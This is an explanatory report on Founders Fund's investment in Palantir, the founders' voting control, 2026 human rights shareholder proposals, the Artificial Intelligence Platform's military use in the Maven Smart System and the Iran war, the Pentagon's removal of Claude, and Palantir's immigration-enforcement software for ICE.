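# Founders Fund and Palantir: investment, the Artificial Intelligence Platform and surveillance controversies

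## What Founders Fund invested in Palantir and who controls the company

Palantir Technologies is an American software company whose programs join and analyse data that its customers already hold. Many customers are armies, intelligence services, police forces and government departments, and Palantir's work for them has drawn protests from religious groups, immigrant rights activists and some of its own shareholders. Peter Thiel co-founded the company in 2003 and has chaired its board ever since. He had previously run the payments firm PayPal, which eBay bought shortly before Palantir was founded. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes two main products. Defence, intelligence and police analysts use Gotham to find patterns across large, scattered datasets. Foundry is a data platform for companies and civilian agencies.

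Founders Fund is a San Francisco venture capital firm, which pools other people's money to buy shares in young companies. Thiel started it in 2005 with his PayPal colleagues Ken Howery and Luke Nosek, and is still a partner. He therefore had a role in both organisations when the firm invested in Palantir. They are still separate, so it matters which of them, or which person, owns a given share or casts a given vote.

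### The early money

Founders Fund did not exist when Palantir began, and by the usual account the first money came from Thiel himself. He and Founders Fund together invested about $30 million early on, according to the same account, which does not separate his money from the firm's. It also includes about $2 million from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that the CIA helped set up to finance technology useful to intelligence agencies. According to summaries of the later funding, Oakhouse Partners and REV, the venture arm of the publisher Reed Elsevier, led rounds in 2006.

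The record supports calling Founders Fund "one of the early backers" of Palantir, but not its "first institutional investor", as is commonly claimed. In-Q-Tel is also an institution, and the usual accounts, which are firmer on amounts than on dates, do not establish whether Founders Fund invested before it. The phrase also suggests that an outsider judged the company worth backing, and Founders Fund was hardly an outsider, since one of its partners chaired Palantir. In-Q-Tel and the reported leaders of the 2006 rounds better fit the description of outside investors.

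Writers often say that Founders Fund made 18.5 times its money on Palantir. The figure appears to come from Mario Gabriele's 2025 history of the firm in the newsletter *The Generalist*, which valued the firm's holding at $3.05 billion in December 2024, 18.5 times the $165 million it had invested in total. This is a valuation on one date, and most of the gain may have been unrealized. Palantir's shares closed 2024 at about $76. Before listing, Palantir disclosed that they had traded privately at an average of $5.35 between January and August 2020. If the $3.05 billion consisted wholly of shares the firm still held, those shares were worth only about $216 million at the 2020 price, not much more than the $165 million paid for them, and nearly all the profit would have come after the listing.

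The multiple is also out of date. Scott (2026), in *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Insiders Send Mixed Signals*, reported that the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, sold shares on 1 December 2026 at an average of $175.02, more than double the price at the end of 2024. This increase has added to Founders Fund's return on any shares it kept, but not on those it sold or handed to its own investors in the meantime.

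### Thiel's stake and his trades in 2026

Under securities law, a person beneficially owns the shares he controls or profits from through funds and trusts, as well as those in his own name. A reported figure for "Thiel's stake" can therefore include shares whose profits belong largely to a fund's investors.

Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, gives a lower bound for Thiel's stake. On 6 April 2026 his affiliates held 58,100,892 shares that he had kept out of the founders' voting pact, or 2.4% of all the common stock. He has more shares inside the pact, but the company combines them with those of Karp, the chief executive, and Cohen, the president. The three men and their affiliates together held about 169 million shares of the two ordinary classes, roughly 7% of the company.

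None of these totals lists Founders Fund's shares separately. "Affiliates" could cover its funds or only Thiel's other vehicles. The agreement also excludes shares if Thiel has only joint voting power over them and no authority to sign it away, which might well be the case for a venture fund with several partners. The voting figures therefore don't show whether Founders Fund still owned Palantir stock in 2026.

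Thiel's own trades are easier to follow because directors must report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 4. On 2 March 2026 he sold 2,000,000 shares for $289.7 million. Paydirt's *Peter Thiel bought $122.3M of Palantir Technologies (PLTR)* describes the second trade, on 20 November, as a purchase of 850,100 shares. A purchase looks odd given the heavy selling by Palantir's insiders, but the details support the description. Insidervault's *PLTR insider trading*, a table built from the Form 4 filings, gives the transaction the code P, for purchase, and splits it into three lots at average prices between $142.91 and $144.61. The account's balance rises after each lot, from zero to 850,100 shares.

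The reports give different dates for when Thiel arranged the purchase. Both trades took place under Rule 10b5-1 plans, which insiders set in advance to avoid accusations of trading on secret information. *Palantir 董事長彼得·蒂爾斥資 1.22 億美元大舉加碼自家股票* (吳, 2026), a report from Taipei, names the buyer as PLTR Holdings II LLC and dates the purchase plan to 14 November 2025, which is the date of the plan behind the March sale. Scott gives August 2026, which is more credible. The Taipei report also describes the purchase as a sign of unusual confidence. If it was, Thiel had that confidence in August, when he set the terms. Over the whole year, he sold some 1.15 million more shares than he bought and took out about $167 million.

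### How the founders' vote works

Palantir designed its stock so that trades on this scale do not affect the founders' joint power. Class A shares, which trade publicly on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. The 1,005,000 Class F shares, all held in a trust for Karp, Cohen and Thiel, have no fixed number of votes. Before each ballot, Palantir calculates how many votes these shares need to bring the three founders' combined voting power to almost exactly half.

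The arithmetic is short. Let T be the votes of all Class A and Class B shares, V the part of T that belongs to the founders, and F the votes of the Class F stock. The founders then have V + F votes out of a total of T + F. For their share to be one half, 2(V + F) must equal T + F, and so

F = T − 2V.

At the record date of 6 April 2026, T was 3,298,279,196 and V was 1,016,238,156, so the formula gives 1,265,802,884 votes. Palantir published a figure of 1,265,802,792 for the election of directors, which is 92 lower because the exact ceiling is 49.999999%, not 50%. Each Class F share carried about 1,260 votes.

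| Holder, 6 April 2026 | Share of common stock | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares inside the voting pact | 4.6% | 931,470,615 | 20.4% |
| Thiel's shares outside the pact | 2.4% | 84,767,541 | 1.9% |
| Class F stock | 0.04% | 1,265,802,792 | 27.7% |
| All other shareholders | 92.9% | 2,282,041,040 | 50.0% |

The number of Class F votes changes with the number of shares and with the founders' trades. In February 2026 Palantir had 2,291,470,751 Class A and 99,199,960 Class B shares, so T was 3,283,470,351. With the founders' April votes as V, the formula gives about 1.251 billion Class F votes. When a founder sells one Class A share to an outsider, V falls by one and F rises by two, which brings the founders back to half of the votes.

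To keep this voting power, the founders must together hold at least 100 million shares and similar securities, a number that drops if one of them leaves the pact. That is about 4% of the stock now outstanding, so they could sell many more shares and still hold half the votes. Below that minimum, each Class F share would carry only ten votes, about ten million in all, a tiny fraction of the company's total. If the votes from the founders' ordinary shares alone ever exceeded the ceiling, the Class F stock would have no votes.

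An agreement among the founders governs how they use this power. Before a meeting, each tells the trustee, Wilmington Trust, how to vote the Class F stock on each item. If at least two give the same instruction, the trustee follows it, and the founders' other shares under the agreement are voted the same way. Any two of the three can therefore direct about 48% of all votes, but Thiel cannot do so alone. He also has 84.8 million votes from shares he left out of the agreement. Palantir counts these votes in V, so they reduce the Class F vote, but he can cast them as he likes, even against the other two founders. Founders Fund itself does not instruct the trustee.

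The ceiling on the founders' voting power is just below a majority, so the other shareholders could technically outvote them, by 92 votes if every share took part. But in 2020 Palantir warned buyers that control would rest with the founders "for the foreseeable future". The ceiling also means that Palantir must have a majority of independent directors, because Nasdaq exempts a company from that rule only if one holder or group has more than half the votes. Palantir's board counts four of its seven members as independent, including Alexander Moore, one of the company's first employees.

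### The stockholder proposals of 2026

In 2026, several investors asked for an outside examination of Palantir's effect on human rights. Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, who looks after five city pension systems with about $311 billion in assets, wrote to one of the company's independent directors on 4 February. In his *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), he asked the independent directors to commission a third-party assessment of Palantir's work for the Department of Homeland Security and its agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and to publish whatever was not proprietary.

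Levine argued partly on financial grounds, saying the contracts might damage the company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and make it harder to recruit. He also objected to the company's governance. Founders and executives hold disproportionate voting power, he wrote, and the board had neither a lead independent director nor a publicly named chair for its nominating committee. On this view, directors who learn about risks mainly from management need a source of information that management does not control.

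Two religious investors put similar requests to a vote. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) was the lead sponsor of Proposal 4, which asked for an independent report on how Palantir checks whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to abuses in conflict zones. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic congregation, led Proposal 5, which asked for a published human rights impact assessment covering the actual and possible harm to people's rights from the company's products in general. Both proposals let the company leave out proprietary information.

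The board opposed both proposals. Palantir told shareholders that the sponsors had some of their facts wrong. It said it is a software company that neither sells personal data nor builds a master database of citizens, and it denied having developed the automated targeting systems that Israel has allegedly used in Gaza. It also pointed to its existing checks, including an internal team for privacy and civil liberties and its refusal to work with certain government agencies, for example in China. Finally, it argued that an outside assessor could not examine its work without making it break its legal obligations, because customers own their data, many contracts are confidential and some are classified. It cited its work for ICE as an example.

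Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), a group that supported the Sisters, replied that the United Nations principles Palantir claims to follow allow a company to limit what it publishes, but not to skip the assessment. The group added that if press reports about Palantir are false, an independent study would be a good way to show it. The board's legal objection is strong for classified military operations but much weaker against Proposal 4, which concerned Palantir's own procedure for vetting and monitoring customers, because a company can describe how it decides without disclosing a customer's files. There is also some tension between the board's claims that the critics are mistaken and that nobody from outside may check, since together they leave readers with only the company's word.

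The proposals had almost no chance of passing. A stockholder proposal at Palantir needs a majority of the votes present, and an abstention counts as a vote against. For these proposals, the company calculates the Class F vote from the shares that take part, which keeps the founders at 49.999999% even when turnout is low. The pact's votes go against a proposal if two founders oppose it, and if no two founders agree, the trustee abstains, which has the same effect. If every share were present and all the founders opposed a proposal, 46 votes against it among the other 2.28 billion would be enough to defeat it.

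On 3 June 2026, Catholic sisters, investors and immigrant rights activists rallied outside Palantir's New York office, half an hour before the annual meeting began online. Both human rights proposals failed (Global Sisters Report, 2026). *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, an entry in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), lists support for Proposal 5 at 12.47% of the vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice announced 56% support among "non-insider" shareholders.

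The 56% figure is too high. If the founders cast half the votes, all of them against, the 12.47% in favor is about 25% of the remaining votes. To reach 56%, insiders would have to cast more than three quarters of the votes, and the ceiling on the founders' voting power keeps them from casting that many. Other insiders could not make up the difference, because all the Class B stock outside the founders' hands carried only about 61 million votes. Subtracting the maximum Class F vote of 1.27 billion could produce a figure that high, but the Class F stock had only as many votes on this proposal as the turnout required.

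The proposal won a quarter of the outside vote, which is considerable support for a measure that had almost no chance of passing. Its supporters included the Californian public pension fund CalPERS, the five New York City pension systems and Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The Sisters filed the proposal again in October 2026 for the next annual meeting.

### Ties through people and through Anduril

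Besides Thiel, Trae Stephens also links Founders Fund and Palantir, having worked at Palantir before he became a partner at Founders Fund. In 2017 he co-founded Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, with Palmer Luckey and several former Palantir employees, including Brian Schimpf, who became its chief executive. Founders Fund backed Anduril from the start, and in December 2024 Anduril and Palantir agreed to work together on preparing military data for artificial intelligence. Founders Fund therefore has an interest in the defence business that Palantir helped to open up, whether or not it has kept its Palantir shares.

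## The Artificial Intelligence Platform and its military use

Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT made large language models famous. These models learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. On its own, a model doesn't have information about a company's inventory or an army's positions, and it can't change anything in their systems. Palantir's Gotham and Foundry already combined that information. AIP lets a language model search it and propose or carry out changes, so users can type a request in plain English instead of building a query.

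Palantir relies on other companies for AIP's models. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, describes AIP as a secure connection to these models. Customers have been able to choose among OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok. Far fewer models were available on classified military networks, which caused problems in 2026.

### Objects, links and actions

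AIP works through what Palantir calls the Ontology, a model of the customer's world. Its objects represent things such as a warehouse, an order or a tank. Links record how objects relate, for example that an order is stored in a particular warehouse. Actions are the changes users may make, such as moving the order elsewhere. An action can alter the record in Palantir's software or send an instruction to another system. Through the Ontology, a language model can look up named objects and use a defined set of actions instead of having to interpret thousands of database tables.

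Palantir's *AIP features* describes three main tools that customers use to build on the platform. AIP Logic lets people without programming skills create functions that use a language model, such as a function that reads a supplier's email and fills in a new delivery date. AIP Chatbot Studio makes assistants that can search the Ontology and use other tools. AIP Evals runs the customer's test cases on these functions, compares models and measures how much the results vary between runs, but it can only find faults that the test cases cover.

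### From a question to a logged action

If a flood closes a manufacturer's warehouse, a planner can ask an AIP chatbot which orders will be late. The software sends the question to a language model, along with a description of the objects and tools that the chatbot may use. The model returns a search request for all orders linked to that warehouse and due this week. Palantir's software runs the search and returns only the orders that the planner has permission to see. The model never receives the others, so its answer will leave them out.

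The model then drafts an action, such as moving 40 orders to a second warehouse. The software checks whether the user or AI agent may take that action under the current conditions. According to Palantir's *Platform overview*, agents "in most patterns" only make proposals, which a person can refine, accept or reject. But the customer can set up an application called Automate to apply changes without waiting for approval. Either way, an audit log records the step, and authorised staff can look it up.

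| Safeguard | Built into the software | Set by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Permission checks on searches | Who may see which objects, for what purpose and how long |
| Actions | A permission check on each action | Which people and AI agents have permission |
| Human approval | Tools that hold a proposal for review | Whether anyone must approve it, and who |
| Audit log | A record of sensitive actions | Who reads the log and what they do about misuse |
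| Testing | AIP Evals | Which cases to test and what result is good enough |

Palantir says in its annual report that decisions affecting people's freedom and opportunity "cannot be left solely to computers". Its software makes this principle easy to follow, but human approval is a setting, so the customer decides whether to follow it. Palantir's *AIP overview* says that features may differ between customers, so a particular army's system may lack a safeguard described in the public documentation.

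The permission checks determine only whether a user may see a record or take an action, not whether the record is true. Palantir's platforms also keep a history of where each piece of data came from and how it has changed, which helps a reviewer who has time to read it.

### What AIP did for the business

Palantir's revenue was $4.48 billion in 2025, 54% from government customers and 46% from commercial ones. The twenty largest of its 954 customers paid an average of $93.9 million each, together about 42% of revenue.

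Growth has since accelerated, with revenue reaching $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported that sales to American companies, at $984 million, had passed sales to the US government, at $953 million, for the first time. Worldwide commercial revenue was $1.168 billion, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call, so governments accounted for 49.5% of the total. Revenue from the US government still almost doubled over the same year.

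It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to AIP, because Palantir bundles it with Foundry and Gotham and does not report AIP revenue separately. The timing suggests a large effect. Annual growth rose from 17% in 2023, when AIP launched, to 56% in 2025, and the company expects about 91% for 2026. Military spending and the general rush to buy AI have presumably also helped.

### Maven Smart System and its buyers

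The best-documented military use of AIP is in the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started that project in 2017 to have AI examine drone video, because it had far more footage than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took on the work in 2019.

The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can pick one, compare nearby aircraft or other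 weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. AIP adds assistants that answer questions about this material, summarise documents and suggest courses of action.

Maven seems to make targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it a further five times faster. Both claims concern output and staffing. CSIS also says the system need not sacrifice rigour or judgment, but offers no comparable measurement of errors.

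By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users, and the limit on Palantir's contract for the wider project had passed $1 billion. That July, the US Army replaced 75 contracts with a single agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. The Army has not promised to spend that much. The deal removed contract and resale fees, according to Altair, a Polish defence publication. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget.

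NATO bought its own version of the system in March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. This version reached full technical capability in June 2026. Poland followed on 27 November 2026 with a five-year contract worth about $300 million. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system* (2026) reported that compatibility with NATO's systems was a key reason for the choice.

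The Polish contract drew protests over dependence on an American supplier. Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026) reports a warning from Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, that the deal would weaken European alternatives. The defence ministry responded to security concerns by keeping all data on Polish military infrastructure and ensuring that the supplier cannot shut the system down remotely. *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) quotes the ministry's assurance that Palantir will have no access to "the data, encryption keys, or remote access to the system". If the contract holds to this, it protects well against spying and sabotage. It does less to address Klicki's concern, because an army that plans its operations in one company's software will find it hard to switch when the five-year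 contract ends.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026), so most of what the public knows about Maven's role comes from news reports and outside analysts.

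These accounts describe Maven as central to the targeting. *The Decoder* summarised two of them. *The Washington Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *The Guardian* reported that it also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

Claude's role is less certain. Some commentators wrote that Central Command used it to generate the targets, but Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes Claude as an interface that helps the operator and coordinates Maven's other components. This account is more convincing because Maven could detect objects and assess bomb damage before it had any language model. It also fits the *Post*'s report if "the system" means Maven as a whole.

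It is even harder to say how many of the strikes happened because of the software. The first day was about twice the scale of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, but the forces, weapons and plans were also different. The pace then fell. By the White House's count, US forces struck over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, calling the campaign the first large-scale combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI. Sankar's company sells the software, so he has an interest in saying this, but the size of the campaign makes his claim plausible.

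The worst known error was at Minab in southern Iran, where an American Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school. The building had been part of the military base next door until a fence separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school ended up on the target list.

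American targeting has several stages at which someone could have noticed the failure at Minab. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches each target with a weapon, and a lawyer advises the commander before planners and operations staff turn the target list into orders. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Defense One infers from the failure that Maven let the process move faster than people could check it.

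That inference is reasonable but unproven. The outdated record was a human mistake that could have killed the same people in a slower war. Blaming the speed would require knowing how long officers spent on this target and whether they looked at recent images. The case does show the limit of Palantir's safeguards, because the missile would still have hit a school even if everyone involved had the right permissions and the log was complete.

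### Losing Claude

During the war, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, the language model in Maven. Palantir had brought Claude to classified networks through AIP in November 2024, and for a time it was the only leading model available there. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

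The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually given to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The designation required contractors, including Palantir, to remove Claude from the products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

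After Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider campaign against the company on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk label in a separate case in September, with one judge dissenting.

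The dispute tested Palantir's claim that customers can swap one model for another. Replacing Anthropic's Claude took months. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). As of September, officials planned to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October, Sankar said Claude had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

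Sankar has an obvious interest in saying so, but his timing matches the officials' plan, and a model that serves mainly as an interface should be replaceable. Getting new models onto secure networks was harder. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and said it would not do so again. The episode also shows that a model maker's rules only weakly restrain the military, which can look for a supplier with looser ones.

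### Does human approval still mean anything?

Karp has long promised that people will stay in charge, and in a 2023 essay in *The New York Times* he argued for military AI that remains subordinate to its human creator. He has also stressed speed. At a company event in March 2026, he spoke of a "have, have-not world" and said a system that cuts the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

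In April 2026 Palantir published a 22-point manifesto summarizing *The Technological Republic*, the 2025 book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. It argues that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that AI-based deterrence will replace it. According to the manifesto, hostile states will build AI weapons whatever American engineers decide, so the only choice is who builds them and for what purpose. It also argues that democracies will lose the power to deter an attack if they hold back.

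This is a serious argument for having such weapons, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain what would restrain China or Russia instead. But it leaves open how carefully an army should check each target. Critics object that when targets arrive too fast for anyone to examine them, the person approving them relies on the machine's judgment and approval becomes a formality.

Rough arithmetic shows why this worries them. If a cell of 20 people, each working twelve hours, handled 1,000 targets in a day, it would have about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target. A cell of 2,000 would have 24 hours. The real figures for Iran are unknown, and staff had surely examined many of the first day's targets before the war. Some of the labour that Maven saves also went on copying data between systems, which protected nobody. Even so, an army that uses all the time saved to strike faster or cut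 staff leaves little time to question each target. It could instead use some of that time to recheck old records, such as the one for the school in Minab.

### Palantir's work for Israel

The strongest evidence that human approval of targets can become a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

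Critics often connect Palantir with Lavender and the Gospel because it agreed in January 2024 to supply Israel's defence ministry with technology for "war-related missions". The company denies any role in either system, but says it is proud to support Israel's defence in other programmes. The denial is credible because *+972* attributed Lavender to the Israeli military's own intelligence corps, and both systems were in use before the agreement.

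But the denial covers only those two systems. Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, wrote in 2025 that there were reasonable grounds to believe Palantir had given Israel its AI platform, which combines battlefield data for automated decisions. Palantir rejects the accusation that it is complicit in crimes in Gaza, but it has not published a description of what its software does for the Israeli military. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Israeli officers use it to choose targets, or how long they take to approve one.

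## Palantir's software in US immigration enforcement

Contract notices, leaked manuals and sworn testimony have revealed far more about Palantir's work for ICE, the immigration agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), than outsiders know about its work for Israel. ICE has two main branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues crimes such as drug smuggling and child exploitation. Enforcement and Removal Operations, the deportation branch, arrests, detains and removes people who are in the country unlawfully. For years Palantir told critics that it worked for HSI, not the deportation branch.

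### Case files for investigators

Palantir began working with ICE in 2010. In 2014 it won a $41 million contract for Investigative Case Management (ICM), which holds investigators' case files. Agents can use ICM to connect a person's records across several databases, search phone numbers and addresses, and find links to other cases. ICE's Homeland Security Investigations also used FALCON, an analysis tool based on Gotham. FALCON still had almost 3,700 active users when ICE retired it in late 2022, according to a Palantir wiki page published in full in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*.

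The two branches were less separate than Palantir's answer implied. The Intercept (2017) reported that deportation officers could also search ICM. That year ICE arrested more than 400 people in an operation against relatives who had taken in children who crossed the border alone. ICE told agents to log these cases in ICM, according to instructions that immigrant rights groups released in 2019. In August 2019 HSI led raids on poultry plants in Mississippi and arrested 680 workers. Amnesty International later reported that ICE had used Palantir's software to plan those raids.

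Workers whom HSI arrested in Mississippi still faced deportation, so the fact that Palantir could name HSI as its customer is weak evidence of what the software was for. In January 2020 Karp conceded that finding undocumented people was part of the company's work, but called that part "de minimis".

### ImmigrationOS

By 2025 Palantir had given up the distinction between HSI and ICE's deportation branch. It told staff on its wiki page that supporting ICE's immigration mission meant expanding into the deportation branch, in work "substantially distinct" from what it had done before.

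HSI also had no alternatives left. It had spent more than $150 million on RAVEn, its own replacement for FALCON, but an inspector general found in August 2026 that agents in six of eleven field offices had largely stopped using RAVEn, according to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. In early 2025, Palantir's engineers spent three weeks at HSI's Innovation Lab on a prototype that showed officers the location and criminal record of people with a final order of removal, whom the government can generally deport without another hearing.

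ICE was satisfied with the result, and in April 2025 it added $30 million to the ICM contract for the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* sets out ICE's justification. The system was to help officers choose whom to arrest, prioritizing members of international criminal groups, violent criminals and people who had overstayed their visas. It was also to record, in near real time, who had left the country voluntarily, and to manage each case from identification to removal. Palantir's wiki describes this case management as matching detainees with available detention space and transport.

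The list of priorities is broad. Overstaying a visa is not in itself a crime, so officers could follow the list exactly and still arrest many people with no criminal record.

ICE held no competition, arguing that President Trump's executive orders on immigration created an urgent need that only Palantir could meet in time. ICM already took in the necessary data and had security approval, which can take months to obtain, and Palantir had more than a decade of experience with the agency. These advantages were real, but all of them resulted from ICE's earlier choices. ICE (2019) had explained that other companies could not modify ICM because they had no access to Gotham's source code, and had promised to look for ways to remove such barriers, but the barriers were higher six years later.

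Urgency is a weaker reason for the renewal. ICE wanted the prototype before 25 September 2025. It awarded Palantir a contract for continued support on that day, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*. The price was $29,898,236, and ICE again named Palantir as the only possible supplier, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*. The potential value of the ICM order has risen by $63.5 million since ICE placed it, to $159.4 million, according to the contracts database HigherGov. The two payments for ImmigrationOS would account for nearly all of that increase.

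Palantir argues that ICE has a legal duty to enforce immigration law and will make fewer mistakes with better data. The wiki page describes scattered records that officers do not trust and agencies that duplicate each other's work. A spokeswoman said the company was non-partisan and had worked with DHS since 2010 under "many administrations". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also noted that Palantir has worked with administrations of both parties. The failure of RAVEn suggests that without Palantir, ICE would have had worse software but no gentler policies.

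Whether better data reduces the number of wrongful arrests also depends on how many people ICE arrests. If better data halved the share of arrests that were wrongful while total arrests tripled, the number of people wrongly arrested would rise by half. Officials with accurate data can also still break the law. Laura Rivera, a lawyer at Just Futures Law, told 404 Media that Palantir's talk of fair treatment "inverts the reality", and pointed to a Maryland father the government deported despite a court ruling that he could stay.

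### How ELITE finds people

The targeting part of ImmigrationOS appears to have become ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App* links the name to a $29.9 million Palantir agreement, the same amount as the September renewal. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* made the tool public in January 2026, drawing on internal ICE material and an officer's sworn testimony.

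ELITE uses records that other organisations collected for their own purposes. They come from private data suppliers and government agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Fortune (2026) reported that ICE's agreement to use Medicaid data covers nearly 80 million patients. Most of them are of no interest to ICE, but the records are useful because patients have good reason to give their insurer a correct address.

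The software combines records that seem to belong to one person into a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth and Alien Number, the government's file number for an immigrant. It then maps the person at the address it has found and gives that address a confidence score from 0 to 100. An officer can filter the map by criminal record, location and other categories, or draw a shape around several streets and select everyone inside it.

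According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the score concerns only the address. A score of 95 does not mean that someone is dangerous or that ICE may lawfully deport them. To judge either, the officer has to rely on the rest of the dossier, which may also contain errors.

A hypothetical example shows how an old address could send officers to the wrong home. A man with a final order of removal gives a hospital his address in 2024, when Medicaid pays for his emergency surgery. He moves a year later and another family takes the flat, but ELITE receives no newer record and still lists his old address, with a score of 80. An officer draws a shape around the street and selects ten people, including him, all with that score. The officers who go to his old flat find a family with no connection to him. If a score of 80 means that eight addresses in ten are right, about two of the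 ten are probably wrong. If the errors are also independent, the chance of at least one wrong address is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

No public test shows whether the real scores are even this reliable. An officer looking for one particular person has a reason to check the address first, but less reason if the aim is to find a street where somebody will be deportable. Testimony about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, suggests that ICE has used ELITE in this second way. An ICE officer said in a deposition that agents used the app to look for "target-rich" areas. Senator Ron Wyden said that agents were picking people to deport "the same way you'd choose a nearby coffee shop", according to a statement reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The officer's testimony fits Wyden's description better than it fits Palantir's stated goal of concentrating on the most serious criminals.

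Language models seem to play a smaller part than the word "AI" suggests. DHS's public inventory of AI uses lists a Palantir service that uses language models to summarise and translate tips from the public for ICE. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that the inventory significantly understates what ELITE can do. The ACLU may well be right, but software can join records and score addresses without a language model, and the public evidence does not show language models choosing whom to arrest.

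### The dispute over Medicaid data

Patients gave Medicaid their addresses to get medical care, and critics fear that immigrants will avoid hospitals if ICE uses those records to find their homes. Palantir has replied by citing agencies' legal authority to share data and the Privacy Act, the main federal law on government records. The digital rights group EFF objects that the reply gives no specific legal basis for using Medicaid data to find people, and that Palantir's own human rights policy requires it to consider foreseeable harm as well as legality. EFF also notes that many people ICE has detained had neither a criminal record nor a final removal order.

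The government has done better on the legal question than EFF's criticism would suggest. A group of states sued in 2025, and Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, at first stopped DHS from using their Medicaid data. In December 2025 he ruled that the law allowed Medicaid to share basic details such as addresses, but he still barred ICE from getting health information or the data of citizens and permanent residents in the states that had sued.

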